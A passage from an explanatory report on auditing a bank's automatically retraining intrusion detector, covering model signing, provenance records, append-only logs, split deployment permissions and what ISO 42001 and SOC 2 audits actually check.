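The third row shows that a detector can still catch 95% of December's attacks, so the current model's lower rate of 73% is mostly due to the pipeline. Comparing the current model only with January's would not reveal this. That comparison suggests the pipeline helped, because the current model is three points better on December's attacks. It is 26 points worse on January's attacks, but that could be a sensible adaptation if those attacks no longer occur. Building a detector like the one in the third row takes engineers' time, but once a quarter seems feasible. They must not train it on the stored attacks.

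### Signatures and logs

An auditor can rely on the records only if nobody could have changed them afterwards. For machine learning, Google (2023) recommended Sigstore and SLSA ("supply-chain levels for software artifacts"), both from ordinary software security. Sigstore signs files and records the signatures in a log. SLSA is a set of requirements for proving how a file was built.

Software for signing models has since become available. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that works with models of any format or size. OpenSSF says the tool supports Sigstore as well as an organisation's own certificates or keys. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security.

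To sign a model on the bank's network, the software would compute a hash for each of the model's files when training ends and list the hashes in a manifest. It would then sign the manifest with a certificate that identifies the training job. Before loading the model, a production server would check that the signature comes from an identity the bank trusts, then recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest. It would refuse the model if either check failed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the user specifies the expected identity when verifying a model, so a valid signature from any other identity isn't enough.

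CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training finishes, because an insider could alter it before a later signature. It also recommends checking the signature again just before loading the model into memory. It describes short-lived certificates as an emerging standard, since an attacker who steals a long-lived key can use it to sign malicious files.

A signature can also cover statements about the model. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a file's integrity ("this model has this hash"), its provenance ("this process made it from these inputs") and its properties ("it scored this much on this test"). The bank's lineage record contains all three. But a signature proves only who made a claim, so a bad model can have an authentic signed record if its training data was poisoned or the test was poor.

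SLSA adds requirements for the system that produces the record. At its higher levels, the build platform generates and signs the provenance record, and the code it runs can't access the signing key. A bug or malicious library in the bank's training code therefore couldn't forge the record of its own run.

A machine-learning bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as datasets, software libraries and any earlier model it builds on. It is most useful after an incident. If a pipeline retrains nightly on the last 21 days of data, each day's events go into 21 models. When analysts discover an intruder's activity in the data for 3 May, they can use the bill of materials to find the models trained on that day's data.

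Signatures don't stop someone from deleting an embarrassing record. An append-only log makes deletion detectable by computing each entry's hash from the new record and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. Changing or removing record 100 changes every later hash. Someone who controls the entire log could recompute them all, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree, which makes it possible to check one record among a million with about 20 hashes. The log still can't contain an update that nobody entered, so production servers should refuse any model without an entry.

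A zero-knowledge proof of training may eventually replace the rerun. It can show that a stated procedure, run on data with a stated hash, produced a particular model, without revealing the data. Such proofs need far more computation than the training itself, which limits them to fairly small models. They also can't show that the data was genuine, complete or correctly labelled. The bank can give its auditor confidential access to the data, so rerunning the training is simpler. A proof would be more useful for a detector from a vendor that won't disclose its training data.

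### Who can write to production

A self-governing pipeline has permission to replace the bank's detector without human approval. An attacker who steals the pipeline's credentials can install a model that never flags their activity, instead of slowly poisoning the data. These credentials therefore need at least as much protection as an administrator's.

The best protection is to divide the permission so that no single part of the pipeline can train, approve and install a model.

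| Part | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | Read snapshots, store and sign challengers | Read the gate's stored attacks or write to production |
| Promotion gate | Test challengers and sign approvals | Change the plan, the limits or the training code |
| Deployment service | Install models that have both signatures | Sign anything or delete log entries |
| Halt switch, held by people | Revoke the deployment service's access | Install a model |

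An attacker would then have to break into both the training job and the gate to install their own model. Credentials that expire after an hour limit the damage if they are stolen. Engineers will still need emergency access when the gate breaks, and the auditor should check each use of that access against an incident report.

The detector also shouldn't be the only software that monitors these accounts, since a malicious model could fail to flag their activity. A simple fixed rule, such as an alert whenever a model enters production without a matching log entry, would work better here than machine learning.

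### What audits examine in practice

Most formal audits examine an organisation's controls and provide little evidence of how well a particular model works. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and monitoring systems in use. A certificate shows that an outside auditor found the organisation met these requirements, but it doesn't cover the recall of any detector or the quality of a promotion gate.

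A SOC 2 report, which many technology companies give their customers, covers security controls. A Type 1 report describes the design of those controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months. The SOC 2 criteria require an organisation to authorise, test and approve changes to its software and data. Auditors usually check a sample of changes for evidence that someone approved each one, but there is no approval ticket when a pipeline deploys a retrained model automatically.

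Auditors could instead treat the promotion gate as an automated control. They often test such controls only once or a few times, because unchanged software should do the same thing again. This reasoning is sound for a rule that blocks payments above a fixed amount. It is weaker for a promotion gate, because the deployed model, the recent traffic and perhaps the test set change from one night to the next even if the code stays the same. Replaying the whole year's decisions is a better test and takes little extra work.

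A bank's internal auditors are better placed to do this because they can get access to the stored attacks and the copy of the pipeline, and they can return every quarter. But they work for the organisation they audit, so an outside review every few years would still be worthwhile. No organisation seems to have published an independent audit of a pipeline that promotes its own intrusion detectors, so it's uncertain how well these methods would work together.

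Scriven and colleagues surveyed 25 commercial AutoML packages in 2022 and found that the tools were also patchy. Some of the survey's entries are unclear because it relied largely on public information.

| Capability | Packages that had it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors the model for deterioration | 14 | 3 |
| Supports auditing | 13 | 4 |
| Can return to an earlier model version automatically | 11 | 2 |
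| Retrains automatically on triggers the user sets | 9 | 2 |
| Monitors drift | 8 | 3 |
| Tests a new model against the live one | 8 | 2 |
| Offers canary releases | 1 | 0 |

None of the open-source packages in the survey automated deployment or offered governance features. Google Cloud's guide now describes monitoring, triggers, model comparison and rollback as parts of one pipeline, and anyone can now sign a model with free software. But no comparable survey shows how many packages have added these features, so a buyer in 2026 should ask the vendor to demonstrate a rollback and produce the complete record of one past model promotion.
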